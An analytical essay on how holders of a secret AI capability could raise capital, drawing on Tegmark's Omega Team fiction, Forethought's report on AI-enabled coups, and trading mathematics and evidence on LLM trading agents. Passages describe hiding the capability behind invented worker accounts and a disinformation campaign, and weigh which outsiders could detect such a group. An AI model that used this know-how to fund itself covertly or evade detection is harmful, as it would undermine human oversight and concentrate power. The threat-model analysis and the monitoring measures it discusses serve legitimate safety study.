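# Raising capital from a secret AI capability through trading, software and contract work

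## The scenario and how to compare ways of raising money

A secret AI capability is an AI system, or a skill of one, that is clearly better than anything publicly available and known only to its holders. The holders could sell access to the system, as AI developers normally do, but that would end the secret. They could instead keep the system to themselves and make money from what it produces, such as trades, software, contract work or inventions. How much they could raise this way matters for AI governance, because money buys computers, staff and influence, and because a group that can fund itself doesn't have to answer outside funders' questions. Their time is limited to the lead window, which runs from when the group gains the capability until someone else has an equivalent one.

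### The Omega Team

Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, told this scenario as fiction in the "Tale of the Omega Team", the opening of his book *Life 3.0*, reprinted in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). The Omegas are a research team inside a company that makes its money from narrow commercial AI. They have nearly finished Prometheus, a system they have made extraordinary at programming other AI systems, while their colleagues think they are decades away from general AI. One Friday morning they set Prometheus to redesign itself. At first it programs slightly worse than they do, but vastly faster, and by nightfall it has improved so much that they turn to making money.

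The team starts with piecework on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people earn small sums for tasks such as transcribing audio or classifying images. Prometheus can do about half of the task categories acceptably, and for each of these it writes a small program that does only that task. The team runs the programs on rented cloud computers under the names of invented workers. Every dollar spent on computing earns more than two dollars, customers pay after about eight hours, and the team spends the proceeds on more computing. The money therefore doubles three times a day, growing eightfold per day, or about 9 percent per hour.

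This soon ends, because tasks start to run short and the team finds that it cannot earn more than about $1 million a day without drawing attention. (Real piecework sites may not pay out that much.) Tegmark gives no opening stake, but a Friday-evening start and a $1 million profit on Sunday imply one of roughly $10,000. At the original rate, that stake would have grown to more than $20 billion within a week. At $1 million a day, the business earns $365 million in a year. That is still a lot of money for a small team, but the hourly return, the most striking number in the story, has almost no effect on the total.

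The team then has to choose a larger business, and it turns down the obvious candidates for different reasons. It rejects share trading partly because new rules on derivatives, introduced after a fictional crash the year before, have narrowed its options. It also expects that trading would beat other investors' returns but earn far less than its own products could. Computer games look much better. *Skyrim*, a real game, took in over $400 million in its first week in 2011, and the team believes Prometheus could make something as addictive in 24 hours with $1 million of cloud computing. If one game brought in $250 million in a week, the $1 million would have doubled about eight times in eight days, a return of 3 percent per hour. Releasing a new set of games every day would bring in $10 billion before long without saturating the market.

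A security specialist on the team talks the others out of selling games. They do not know how Prometheus's goals will change as it redesigns itself, so they keep it off the internet and run the programs it writes inside a sealed simulated computer that lets one file in and one file out. That works for a transcription, but a graphics-heavy game needs the full hardware of the buyer's machine, where a hidden program could spread. A curious buyer could also take the code apart. The same objection rules out most other software, a market that Tegmark puts at hundreds of billions of dollars. The objection is about safety rather than economics, so it would not deter a group that trusted its system more or cared less about the risk.

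That leaves animated films, which are valuable, purely digital and harmless to open. Making the first one uses most of a day's $1 million in computing. The website launches the following Friday with three series of three episodes each. The first episode of each series is free, and the rest cost 49 cents each. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month. After two months the company has overtaken Netflix, and after three it takes in over $100 million a day.

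These figures deserve some suspicion. At 49 cents an episode, $100 million a day means more than 200 million paid episodes daily from a company three months old. Tegmark assumes that the films are cleverer than Hollywood's, that they cost almost nothing to make, and that heavy advertising works. He also assumes that the company can withstand the attention it attracts. Commentators in the story speculate that it has a powerful AI, but a disinformation campaign mostly puts them off. By then the business has spokespeople, screenwriters, subcontractors and engineers building data centres, any of whom might have noticed something odd and said so. No rival laboratory catches up in the years the story covers. The story is a useful worked example of how money from one route pays for the next, but it is not evidence that the sums are attainable.

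Tegmark also implies that the team's rejection of trading was temporary. Some years into the story, investment firms around the world find that their trading algorithms have stopped working because somebody unnamed keeps outguessing them.

### Exclusive access, and what money adds to it

The Omegas end up running the planet. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, covers a less fantastic version of that outcome, in which a small group, or even one person, uses advanced AI to seize a state. They name exclusive access as one of three risk factors, alongside AI workforces that openly obey a single leader and AI systems with hidden loyalties. Exclusive access means that a few people hold far stronger capabilities than everyone else in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. They argue that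 if everyone had the same capabilities, different actors could keep one another in check.

Davidson and his co-authors expect access to frontier AI systems to narrow both across projects and within them. The number of leading projects may shrink because the cost of developing a frontier system rises about 2.5 times a year, governments may merge projects for security, and the first project to automate AI research may pull away from the rest. They cite Davidson's estimate of a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated, better software alone will produce as much progress as three years did at recent rates. A four-month lead would then be about as large as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Within projects, companies already use models internally for months before release, and as the models grow more dangerous, most employees may lose access while senior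 executives keep it.

The report also lists considerations that point away from concentration. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year, so poorer groups can often replicate a frontier capability one or two years later. Since 2020, more than twenty groups have trained models that were close to the most expensive of their time, compared with four in the previous two decades. Thieves may also copy a model. The report judges these considerations weaker than those pointing to concentration. Any estimate of how long a secret capability would keep earning money also depends on how quickly capabilities spread, because that determines how long the lead lasts.

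Forethought argues that a project with a large enough lead could extend it by buying more chips or by lobbying for restrictions on competitors. Both cost money, and so does physical force. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson says it is "a lot less clear" that a head of state could stage a coup with exclusive access alone. He thinks superior AI would most likely be used to work out how to get loyal systems installed across the army and the government. The alternative he describes, quickly building powerful automated weapons in a small set of factories, would need capital as well as clever designs.

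Money would do little for the rest of the problem. It does not give a group command of an existing army, and it does not make up for a lost lead once rivals have caught up. Private earnings would add little to the position of a president, who already has an office, a budget and legal authority. They would help a group outside government more, because it has none of these, although people dispute whether money would be the limiting factor even there.

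The largest sums in the Forethought report also do not apply to a secret group. The report describes trillions of dollars in revenue and investment, reasoning that about half of world output, some $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and that AI able to outdo people at most tasks might earn a similar share. In its forecast, revenue lags while the economy adopts the technology, and investors put in money before the revenue arrives. Both the revenue and the investment depend on a company selling AI labour to the whole economy or showing investors what it has, which a group hiding its capability cannot do.

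In one respect, though, secret fundraising is easier, because a group could plausibly start making money long before it had anything that would help it seize a state. The report concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, whereas Prometheus made its first million dollars from transcription and image labeling.

### Private groups and insiders

Two kinds of group might be in this position, and almost every later estimate depends on which one it is. The first is a private group with little capital. Its few members have found a better method, and they have savings, perhaps a small firm, and no reputation. They must rent their computers, and their counterparties (the traders, brokers, banks, customers, investors and sellers they deal with) have no particular reason to trust them. The second is a group of insiders at an established AI company, who can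 use its computers, name and cash.

Insiders seem more likely than outsiders to hold a secret capability. Davidson points out on AXRP that an AI company has exclusive access to its own systems by default, while a government would have to intervene substantially in development to get such access. The Omegas are unusual insiders. They rely on the company's cluster, salaries and tolerance for speculative work, but they avoid asking its finance chief for money, which their piecework income makes unnecessary. The $10,000 stake therefore understates what the plan cost, because the company had already paid for the research, staff and machines. A private group starting from nothing would have to find that money before it earned its first dollar.

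If insiders use the company's resources, its finance department will ask what payments are for, and its board can ask why a cluster is busy. The proceeds also belong to the company, unless the insiders are stealing from it. A chief executive who uses a secret system to earn money for the company has an easier time than a team hiding the work from its employer, because the spending need not look strange to anyone inside, but the revenue then appears in the company's books.

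Different parties are also in a position to detect each of the two groups. Forethought recommends that AI developers log and review internal use of their models, build security that holds even against senior executives, and disclose how they use their computing power. It proposes these measures to guard against coups, but the same records would show a model secretly working for someone's private profit. The measures would not cover a private group that trained its own system. Its cloud provider, bank and counterparties are best placed to notice what it is doing.

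### Speed, capacity, starting capital and visibility

These routes can be compared on four measures. Speed is how soon after starting work the group has money it can spend, and how fast that money then grows. Capacity is the most money a route can absorb or pay out in a given period before its returns decline. Starting capital is everything the group must put in before the first income arrives, including computers, licences, collateral and wages. Visibility is how much outsiders can see of the money, the people or the capability behind a route. Different outsiders may see different parts. For example, a piecework customer sees only a correct transcript, while the cloud provider sees a very large bill.

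The routes in the Nautilus text compare as follows.

| Route | Speed | Capacity | Starting capital | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecework | Money doubles every eight hours | About $1 million a day | Roughly $10,000 by inference, plus the company's cluster | Thousands of worker accounts; cloud bills |
| Share trading (rejected) | Faster than other investors, slower than products | Rules on derivatives limit it | Not given | Years later, other firms' algorithms fail |
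| Games (rejected) | $250 million in a week per game, as a hope | Over $10 billion | $1 million of computing per game | Any buyer can inspect the code |
| Animated film | $10 million a day after one month | Over $100 million a day after three months, still growing | Most of $1 million for the first film, plus advertising and staff | A famous brand; press speculation about AI |

The measures interact, and starting capital matters more when the route is slower. Suppose a private group has $10,000 and a group of insiders has $10 million, a thousandfold gap that takes about ten doublings to close. If money doubles every eight hours, the private group is a little over three days behind. If it doubles once a year, which would be exceptional for an ordinary investor, the private group is ten years behind and its lead window has very probably closed. Limited capacity reduces the richer group's advantage,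 because that group reaches the ceiling sooner and gains nothing from money it cannot use.

Comparisons between routes also go wrong when they treat different kinds of money as equivalent. Cash is money the group has available to spend, like the piecework earnings that the Omegas turn into computing the same day. A run rate is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A company that brings in $10 million a day for a month has a run rate of about $3.6 billion, but it has received only about $300 million, from which it must pay its costs. A paper valuation is the price of a whole company implied by the sale of a small part of it. If an investor pays $100 million for newly issued shares amounting to 1 percent of a company, the valuation is $10 billion, but the company has only the $100 million to spend. Assets under management belong to a fund's clients. A fund that manages $1 billion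 and charges a yearly fee of 2 percent earns $20 million before expenses, plus any agreed share of the profits, and must return the rest when clients ask for it.

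## How a trading edge turns into money, and what limits it

Trading pays in cash and needs no product, customers or brand. A group with a secret capability would need an account, some money and forecasts better than those already reflected in prices. Traders call that advantage an edge. If a share costs $100 and the group has good reason to expect an average price of $100.50 tomorrow, its edge is 0.5 percent. If the share typically moves by 2 percent a day, a group that trades it daily with that edge will still lose money about two days in five.

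While the group is poor, its income depends on how fast it can compound its winnings without going broke, and once it is rich, on how much it can trade before its own orders use up the edge.

### Compounding and the Kelly rule

A percentage loss hurts a compounding trader more than an equal percentage gain helps. A portfolio that gains 50 percent and then loses 50 percent is down by a quarter. Over many bets, this effect lowers the growth rate below the average return by about half the variance of the returns. Borrowing to take larger positions raises the expected return in proportion to their size, but the reduction in growth rises with the square of their size, so past some point more borrowing slows growth.

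Suppose a strategy is expected to return m a year above the safe interest rate, with a volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly return) of σ. A trader whose positions are worth L times her own capital then grows it at a rate of Lm − L²σ²/2 above the safe rate. This growth is fastest when L is m/σ², which is the Kelly rule, and it then equals half the square of m/σ. The ratio m/σ is the Sharpe ratio, the usual measure of a strategy's return relative to its risk. Doubling the Sharpe ratio therefore quadruples the maximum growth rate above the safe rate, and *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment* (2021) derives the same relation for portfolios of many assets.

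For a Sharpe ratio of 3, the maximum growth rate is 4.5 a year, compounded continuously. At that rate, capital typically multiplies by about 4.5 in four months and 90 in a year. The table also gives the multiples for lower ratios, all excluding interest at the safe rate. Half Kelly means holding positions half as large as the Kelly rule prescribes.

| Sharpe ratio | Four months, full Kelly | One year, full Kelly | Four months, half Kelly | One year, half Kelly |
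|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 1.9 times | 7.4 times | 1.6 times | 4.5 times |
| 3 | 4.5 times | 90 times | 3.1 times | 29 times |

At full Kelly and a Sharpe ratio of 3, a private group with $10,000 would have about $900,000 after a year, and insiders with $10 million would have about $900 million. The private group would need about eighteen months to reach the insiders' starting point. Large hedge funds grow far more slowly. NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025* lists returns of 10.2 percent for Citadel's flagship fund and 34 percent for Bridgewater's Pure Alpha II, which had its best year ever. Whether an AI system could reach a Sharpe ratio of 3 has to be judged from the measured returns of AI traders, but even a group that had such a system could not grow its money at the rate in the table, because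 the formula assumes that the trader can borrow without limit at the safe rate, adjusts her positions continuously, and knows exactly how good her edge is.

The limit on borrowing is the most restrictive of these for a small group. A diversified strategy might have a volatility of 10 percent a year before any borrowing. With a Sharpe ratio of 3, it would return 30 percent above the safe rate, and under the Kelly rule the group would hold positions worth 30 times its capital. A fall of little more than 3 percent in those positions would wipe the group out, and few lenders would finance them. An ordinary customer of an American broker can generally borrow no more than half the price of a share, which limits positions to twice the customer's capital. Under that limit, the strategy would multiply capital by about 1.8 in a year, compared with 90 at the Kelly size. Derivatives or a prime broker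 (a bank that lends to hedge funds and holds their securities) would allow larger positions. With positions worth ten times its capital, the group would multiply its capital by about 12 in a year.

A trader following the rule also has to reduce her positions continuously as she loses money, which she may be unable to do if prices jump or lenders force a sale. Situational Awareness, a technology-focused hedge fund that had grown to $45 billion, lost 67 percent in July 2026 as semiconductor shares fell. According to News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026), its leverage had reportedly reached 400 percent, and it had to sell most of its listed shares to repay its banks. It sold part of the portfolio to Citadel at a discount. If 400 percent means positions worth four times its capital, a 17 percent fall in those positions would account for the 67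 percent loss.

Traders also never know their edge exactly. Someone who believes her Sharpe ratio is 3 when it is really 1.5 will hold positions twice as large as she should, and her money will grow only at the safe rate. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) gives the best fraction of full Kelly as s²/(s² + τ²), where s is the true Sharpe ratio and τ is the typical error in estimating it. When the error is as large as the edge, the best fraction is one half, and betting full Kelly on the raw estimate again produces no growth above the safe rate.

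A new strategy's short record leaves a large error in its measured Sharpe ratio. After T years of trading, the error is about 1 divided by the square root of T, which is 3.5 after one month and 1.7 after four. For a true ratio of 3, the formula gives about 43 percent of full Kelly after one month and 75 percent after four. The group could get a longer record by testing its system on past prices, provided the system had no prior information about how those years turned out.

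Most traders would bet less than full Kelly even if they were certain of their edge. At a Sharpe ratio of 3, full Kelly means a yearly volatility of 300 percent. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, shows that with continuous betting at full Kelly, the probability of ever falling to a given fraction of the starting stake equals that fraction, so a trader has an even chance of seeing her stake halve at some point. At half Kelly the chance is one in eight, and she keeps three quarters of the growth rate. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) describes half Kelly as a very common choice in practice.

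### The square-root law of price impact

The Kelly formula does not depend on how much money the trader has. In a real market, however, buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, and this price impact is the main reason returns fall as a fund grows. Large traders therefore split an order into many small ones and spread them over hours or days. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) notes that impact still comes to dominate the total cost as orders get larger.

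A simple approximation puts the cost per dollar traded at s√(Q/V), where s is the daily volatility of the share, Q is the size of the whole order and V is the value of all trading in the share that day. An order four times as large costs twice as much per dollar. With an edge of a, the trader earns aQ and pays Q × s√(Q/V). Her profit is highest when

Q = V × (2a/3s)²,

and at that size impact takes two thirds of the edge. She keeps a profit of one third of a on every dollar of the order.

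Suppose a share has a daily volatility of 2 percent and $1 billion of trading a day. With an edge of 0.5 percent, the most profitable order is about $28 million and earns about $46,000. With an edge of 1 percent, the most profitable order is $111 million and earns about $370,000. Doubling the edge makes the order four times as large and doubles the profit on each dollar, so total profit rises eightfold. In general, total profit grows with the cube of the edge.

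A system that forecasts twice as well as the best existing one is worth much more than twice as much. But the group's lead is limited, and its profit falls steeply as rivals begin to catch up. If their trading halves the group's remaining edge, its best possible profit falls by seven eighths, well before anyone has an equivalent system.

Profit is also proportional to V, so the trader can add up the daily trading in all the shares where she has an edge. For every $100 billion of daily trading in shares like this one, a 0.5 percent edge is worth about $4.6 million a day, or $1.2 billion over a trading year. A 1 percent edge is worth about $9 billion a year. Averaging even 0.5 percent a day on a single share with 2 percent volatility gives a Sharpe ratio of about 4 before costs, and very few traders can have had that on one share, let alone hundreds. The orders that maximize profit at a 0.5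 percent edge would also total $2.8 billion a day, so a group starting with $10 million would run short of capital long before the size of the market limited its profit.

The evidence for the square-root law is unusually good for finance. Most earlier studies used orders from particular firms, such as a sample of 700,000 executed by Citigroup. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019, with identifiers for individual trading accounts. They treated a run of orders in the same direction from one account as a single large order, and measured how the price move grew with its size. Across 2,299 measurements of liquid stocks, the exponent averaged 0.489, compared with 0.5 for an exact square root. A simulation with an exact square root built in gave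 the same average, which suggests that the small shortfall comes from the method.

They then did the same for 1,293 active traders and found an average exponent of 0.493. These traders presumably differed a lot in skill and strategy, so even a group that was very good at placing orders would probably find that its costs followed the same law. It might have a lower coefficient, and so a lower cost at every order size. These results come from one exchange, though, and may not hold elsewhere. The 2011 paper cites an earlier estimate of about 0.7 for London.

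The worked example leaves out the cost of selling the position, which makes its profits too high, and charges every dollar the full price move, which makes them too low. The square-root law gives the price move by the end of the order, and earlier purchases cost less. If the price follows the same square-root curve during the order, the average cost per dollar is two thirds of the final move. Sato and Kanazawa's average coefficient across stocks is 0.84, so buying costs about 0.56 × s√(Q/V) per dollar. Selling costs about the same, so a round trip costs slightly more than the example assumed, and the example's profits are about a quarter too high. With the average coefficient across individual traders, 1.5, they are four times too high, and the $46,000 becomes about $12,000. A position that ends in a cash payment, such as shares in a company acquired for cash, has no selling cost.

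### How trading reveals what the trader knows

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, built the standard model of how price impact arises when some traders know more than others. One trader, the insider, knows what an asset will finally be worth. ("Insider" here means anyone with better information, whether or not trading on it is legal.) Noise traders buy and sell at random, for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. Market makers take the other side of every trade and set the price. They see only the total of all orders, so they cannot tell which are the insider's. Because they know an insider may be present, they raise the price whenever buying exceeds selling.

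The insider limits his buying because it raises the price. In a single round of trading, his expected profit is half the standard deviation of the asset's value, as the market sees it, times the standard deviation of the noise traders' net order. If the secret typically moves the value of a share by $5, and the noise traders' purchases and sales typically differ by a million shares, he expects to make $2.5 million. If he can trade continuously until the secret comes out, he expects twice that, $5 million.

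Profit in this model therefore depends on how much the insider knows that others don't, and on the volume of uninformed trading, which Kyle describes as camouflage for the insider's orders. If this noise trading doubles, the insider doubles his own orders and his profit doubles, but prices reveal no more of his information than before.

Noise trading hides the insider's information only for a while. His orders are small compared with the noise, but they keep pushing the price in the same direction while the noise cancels out. After one round of trading, the price reflects half of his information, measured by the reduction in the market's uncertainty. With continuous trading, the price absorbs the information at a steady rate until all of it is public at the end, so he can't earn the full profit without revealing the whole secret.

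Unlike Kyle's insider, a group with a secret AI system can keep producing new forecasts. Trading on a forecast builds it into the price until no profit is left, but doesn't reveal the method behind it. Kyle's market makers never learn who the insider is, but brokers and regulators can see individual accounts and might find out.

The model also suggests that a group has an advantage if nobody suspects its capability. Kyle's market makers know how well informed the insider is likely to be and set prices accordingly. If the insider's secrets are typically twice as large, the market makers make prices respond twice as strongly to orders, so the insider's expected profit only doubles. If they did not know that an unusually good forecaster had appeared, prices would respond as weakly as before, and doubling the edge would quadruple the expected profit. Kyle does not analyse this case, but the result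 follows from his formula for profit at a given level of price response. The advantage would presumably last until the market makers noticed their losses and adjusted, which they could do without learning the cause.

Kyle's model is wrong in at least one important respect, because it has prices move in proportion to the size of an order, whereas measured price moves follow the square root. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), another study of Tokyo data, argues that the law arises mechanically from the way markets process orders. Its evidence is that even the small pieces of a large order have a square-root impact, which then fades. If this is right, a group cannot avoid impact by appearing uninformed, because uninformed orders move prices too. The fading also favours a group that pauses before selling, since its own impact has time to wear off.

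### Medallion and Renaissance's larger funds

The best-known trading fund to have reached its capacity is Medallion, run by Renaissance Technologies, which the former mathematics professor Jim Simons founded. Gregory Zuckerman published its returns in his 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*. They averaged 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing year, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. Bradford Cornell, the professor in the title, told the magazine that he had read thousands of papers on investment performance and never seen anything like it. LeCompte's *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?* summarises Cornell's comparison, in which Medallion compounded at 63.3 percent a year after trading costs, while an investor with perfect timing of the stock market would have earned 39.8 percent.

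Even so, a Kelly bettor with a Sharpe ratio of only 1 could match that rate. Zuckerman's account of Medallion's success, quoted in The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, suggests that its ratio was much higher. He credits ample, cheap leverage, which lenders offered because the returns were so consistent, along with better data and staff and a willingness to cap the fund. The Kelly limit was therefore probably not what held Medallion's returns to 66 percent.

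Size is a better explanation. At 63.3 percent a year, $1 million compounding for 31 years becomes about $4 trillion. Medallion never came close to that. youngandcalculated, in *Quant Enthusiasts*, puts the fund at about $10 billion and says Renaissance pays out profits every year to keep it there. If it grew, larger trades would cost more and more capital would be trading on the same price patterns. Crossing Wall Street's *The Medallion Fund* puts it at $5 billion after seventeen years and says about a third of the staff held doctorates. At $10 billion, an average year brings in about $6.6 billion before fees. Faster Than Normal's *The Number That Shouldn't Exist* puts total trading profits at well over $100 billion. The last few figures are rough because they come from newsletters and blogs about a very secretive firm.

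Renaissance also runs larger funds for outside investors. Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* quotes Cornell calling their returns "relatively mundane". In the first seven months of 2026, Renaissance Institutional Equities returned 4.5 percent and Institutional Diversified Alpha 14 percent, according to News Anyway. The gap with Medallion is sometimes narrower, as in 2016, when the equities fund made 21.5 percent and Medallion 25 percent after its much higher fees, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020). Still, Renaissance would have every reason to run more outside money if it could earn anything like Medallion's average return on it. Its best edges seem to be in fast trades that can absorb only a limited amount of money.

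Medallion's gains are less unusual in dollars than in percentage terms. Millennium, a hedge fund firm managing $83.5 billion, gained 10.5 percent in 2025, or very roughly $9 billion.

### Jane Street

Jane Street, a New York market maker launched in 2000, earns far more than Medallion. It made $39.6 billion in net trading revenue in 2025, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street's $40 bn trading revenue tops rivals* (2026). By the end of July 2026 it had passed $40 billion for the year, despite losing about $15 billion that month. These figures and Medallion's $6.6 billion suggest that a single fund can make only a limited amount from fast trading, but that a firm working across shares, bonds, options, commodities and currencies can make several times as much.

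Not all of this is ordinary trading profit. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Lost $15 Billion in Its First Down Month* points out that the 2025 figure includes gains on long-term investments, and the firm was an early investor in Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave. The 2026 figures are even harder to interpret. First-quarter revenue was $16.1 billion and profit $10.3 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss*. Adding back the July loss implies second-quarter revenue of about $39 billion, as much as in all of 2025. The July losses came largely from the trades that had done well in the spring, according to an internal memo that the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in August 2026. Much of the spring's revenue was therefore probably a gain from holding assets that happened to rise, which is weak evidence of how much a forecasting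 edge can earn.

Jane Street also needs things that a better forecasting system would not supply. It trades on exchanges around the world and handles thousands of trades within milliseconds. Finance News Network's *Jane Street Records Staggering Q1 Trading Haul* says another important part of its business is holding positions for anything from several minutes to days. In August 2026 it issued $14.6 billion of bonds to refinance its debts, which also let it pay for technology and expand its trading strategies. The Chinese report adds that the firm accepted noticeably higher borrowing costs to disclose less.

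Virtu, a smaller market maker, is publicly traded, so its reported results give a clearer idea of the capital involved. In the third quarter of 2026 it had $3.4 billion of trading capital and adjusted net trading income of $704 million, or about $11 million a day, according to Benzinga's *Virtu Finl Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Insiders who started with $10 million and compounded at full Kelly with a Sharpe ratio of 3 would need nearly sixteen months to reach $3.4 billion. A private group starting with $10,000 would need almost three years, even if it could borrow as much as the Kelly rule calls for.

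## What AI systems have earned in financial markets so far

*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) tested a strategy that used GPT-4 to rate news headlines. The October 2025 revision reports a Sharpe ratio of 2.97 before trading costs. At a ratio of 3, the Kelly rule would multiply a small stake ninetyfold in a year, but the strategy's ratio fell steeply during the test. Later studies of AI agents that choose their own trades have mostly found no edge.

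### GPT-4 and the headlines

The researchers told GPT-4 to act as a financial expert and classify each headline as good, bad or uncertain news for the company's share price in the short term. They bought the shares with good news and sold short those with bad news, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. The 159,137 observations cover 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024. The training data of this version of GPT-4 ended in September 2021, so it contained nothing from that period.

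In December 2023, the insurer Cigna stopped trying to buy its rival Humana and announced a large share buyback. A data vendor's software scored the headline about this news as good for Humana, but GPT-4 rated it as bad because Humana's shareholders might lose the premium a buyer would have paid.

Most company news comes out while the market is closed. A portfolio based on GPT-4's ratings of this overnight news would have gained an average of 3.06 percent a day from the first price move, with gains on 93.3 percent of days. Traders who learn the news from the headline cannot earn that, because the shares open the next morning at a price that already includes the reaction. They can profit only from the drift, a further move in the same direction. Buying at the open and selling at the close earned 0.34 percent a day, a ninth as much, and made money on 58 percent of days. The second day added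 0.19 percent, and there was no measurable gain after that.

The drift came mainly from bad news and small companies. Short sales supplied 0.26 of the 0.34 percent. A change of rating from bad to good raised the next day's return by about 1 percentage point for small companies and by less than 0.2 points for the rest. In the largest third of companies, bad news produced no drift.

Shares in small companies trade thinly, so a trader's own orders soon move the price enough to erase the profit. Suppose $10 million of such a share trades each day, its daily volatility is 4 percent, and the trader has an edge of 0.5 percent. By the formula given earlier, the most profitable order is about $70,000 and earns a little over $100. Repeating this in twenty such shares every day would earn just under $600,000 a year and tie up $1.4 million. A private group with $10,000 could not afford this, and the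 profit would be small for insiders who already have $10 million.

Trading costs also matter a great deal because the strategy replaces nearly all its holdings every day. Before costs, it returned about 700 percent over the whole period. Lopez-Lira and Tang calculate that a cost of 5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for each purchase and sale cuts this to a little over 300 percent, and 10 basis points to a little over 100 percent. At 20 basis points, the strategy loses money. At 10 basis points, its Sharpe ratio is 1.29, and full Kelly betting would multiply capital by 2.3 in a year, compared with about 82 at a Sharpe ratio of 2.97. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could use the strategy.

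It also became less profitable over time. The Sharpe ratio errors below follow the earlier rule of about 1 divided by the square root of the number of years.

| Period | Sharpe ratio before costs | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

The overall fall is about twice its error, so it is probably real, but the individual steps are too noisy to show when it happened. Lopez-Lira and Tang tentatively attribute it to investors adopting language models, and say changing market conditions may also have contributed. The timing only partly fits the language-model explanation. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, too late to explain much of the first drop, although hedge funds had begun to adopt generative AI in larger numbers that year.

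### How a test can show profits that nobody could have earned

Lopez-Lira and Tang avoided the commonest errors in backtests, which simulate a strategy on past prices. Many other studies of AI traders have not.

The first error is to test a model on years covered by its training data. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always giving the more common direction. Its answers also ranked the moves well, with a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be perfect. For periods after the model's training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could easily be chance. However, this recall did not improve the model's forecasts from price data, which were no more accurate when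 Wang added the companies' names and the dates. Recall is still a good reason to distrust a backtest on old data, because it might improve the forecasts of another model or with another prompt.

Matching news to prices by date is a less obvious error. The American market closes at 16:00 New York time, and a company may publish its results at 16:05. A backtest that joins the two by date lets the trader buy at the 16:00 price knowing the 16:05 news. Wang measured the effect by testing a simple rule on 2026 data. The rule buys for one day after a headline about better results than expected or a raised outlook, and sells short after the opposite. Joined by date, it earned 32.0 basis points per trade. When the test used each headline's actual publication time and traded at the next market opening, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came from trades on 178 headlines published after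 the close, which seemed to earn 103 basis points each but actually lost 8.3.

Backtests also tend to use companies that are well known today, which are the ones that did well. Wang's own list, made up of 56 of the largest American companies of 2026, has this flaw. Holding all of them equally through 2020 would have returned 40.1 percent, compared with 17.2 percent for a fund tracking the S&P 500, so an agent choosing from the list at random would have looked like a good stock picker.

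In a rising market, even a trader who simply holds shares looks skilful. Analysts usually correct for this by comparing the portfolio's daily returns with those of the whole market and of known styles, such as buying small companies, growth companies or recent winners. Alpha is the return left over after subtracting what the portfolio's exposure to the market and these styles would have earned. Investors can get that exposure from cheap index funds, so alpha is the part a better forecaster would have to supply.

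A single test run is weak evidence of an agent's trading skill. In Wang's study, two runs of the same model over the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average when only the random seed differed. The best and worst of the six models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. A developer who runs an agent several times and publishes only the best run can therefore report skill that the agent does not have.

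### Published agents over two decades

Some of the most optimistic results come from very short tests of a few well-known stocks. FinMem, an agent that gives a language model a layered memory of past events, reportedly made 61.8 percent on Tesla between October 2022 and April 2023, while the stock lost 20.5 percent. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* and got 19.9 percent with one model and 5.3 percent with another. Both versions still beat holding Tesla stock, but on Netflix both did worse than holding the stock.

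Li and colleagues then tested FinMem and a second agent, FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. For each test window, they chose new companies from the historical lists of the S&P 500, including companies that later left the stock market. With five companies picked at random, holding the shares returned 6.7 percent a year, while FinAgent made 4.5 percent and FinMem lost 0.1 percent. With companies whose shares had recently risen, FinAgent made 14.0 percent a year and holding made 9.9 percent. But FinAgent took much more risk for each unit of return, and neither its estimated alpha of 6.6 percent nor any other alpha they measured was statistically distinguishable from zero.

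The agents' timing was poor. In years when the index rose by at least 20 percent, FinAgent's average Sharpe ratio was 0.12, compared with 0.61 for holding the shares. In years when the index fell by at least 20 percent, its average ratio was -0.38, slightly worse than holding. FinMem did worse than FinAgent in both kinds of year and lost more to commissions because it traded too much.

These results are stronger evidence than their dates suggest, because the models trailed even though they had probably seen material about much of the period in training, which should have helped them. But the agents could only take long positions and traded each company separately, so the tests provide little evidence about a system that can build a portfolio or sell short.

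### Live tests

Audited accounts of a fund whose trades an AI system chose would be better evidence than any backtest. The recent gains and losses of the fund Situational Awareness do not count, because people made its investment decisions. Live benchmarks are weaker evidence than audited accounts. They give models current prices and news, and record what the models would have earned. The models cannot have seen the outcomes in training, but results take time to collect because each trading day happens only once.

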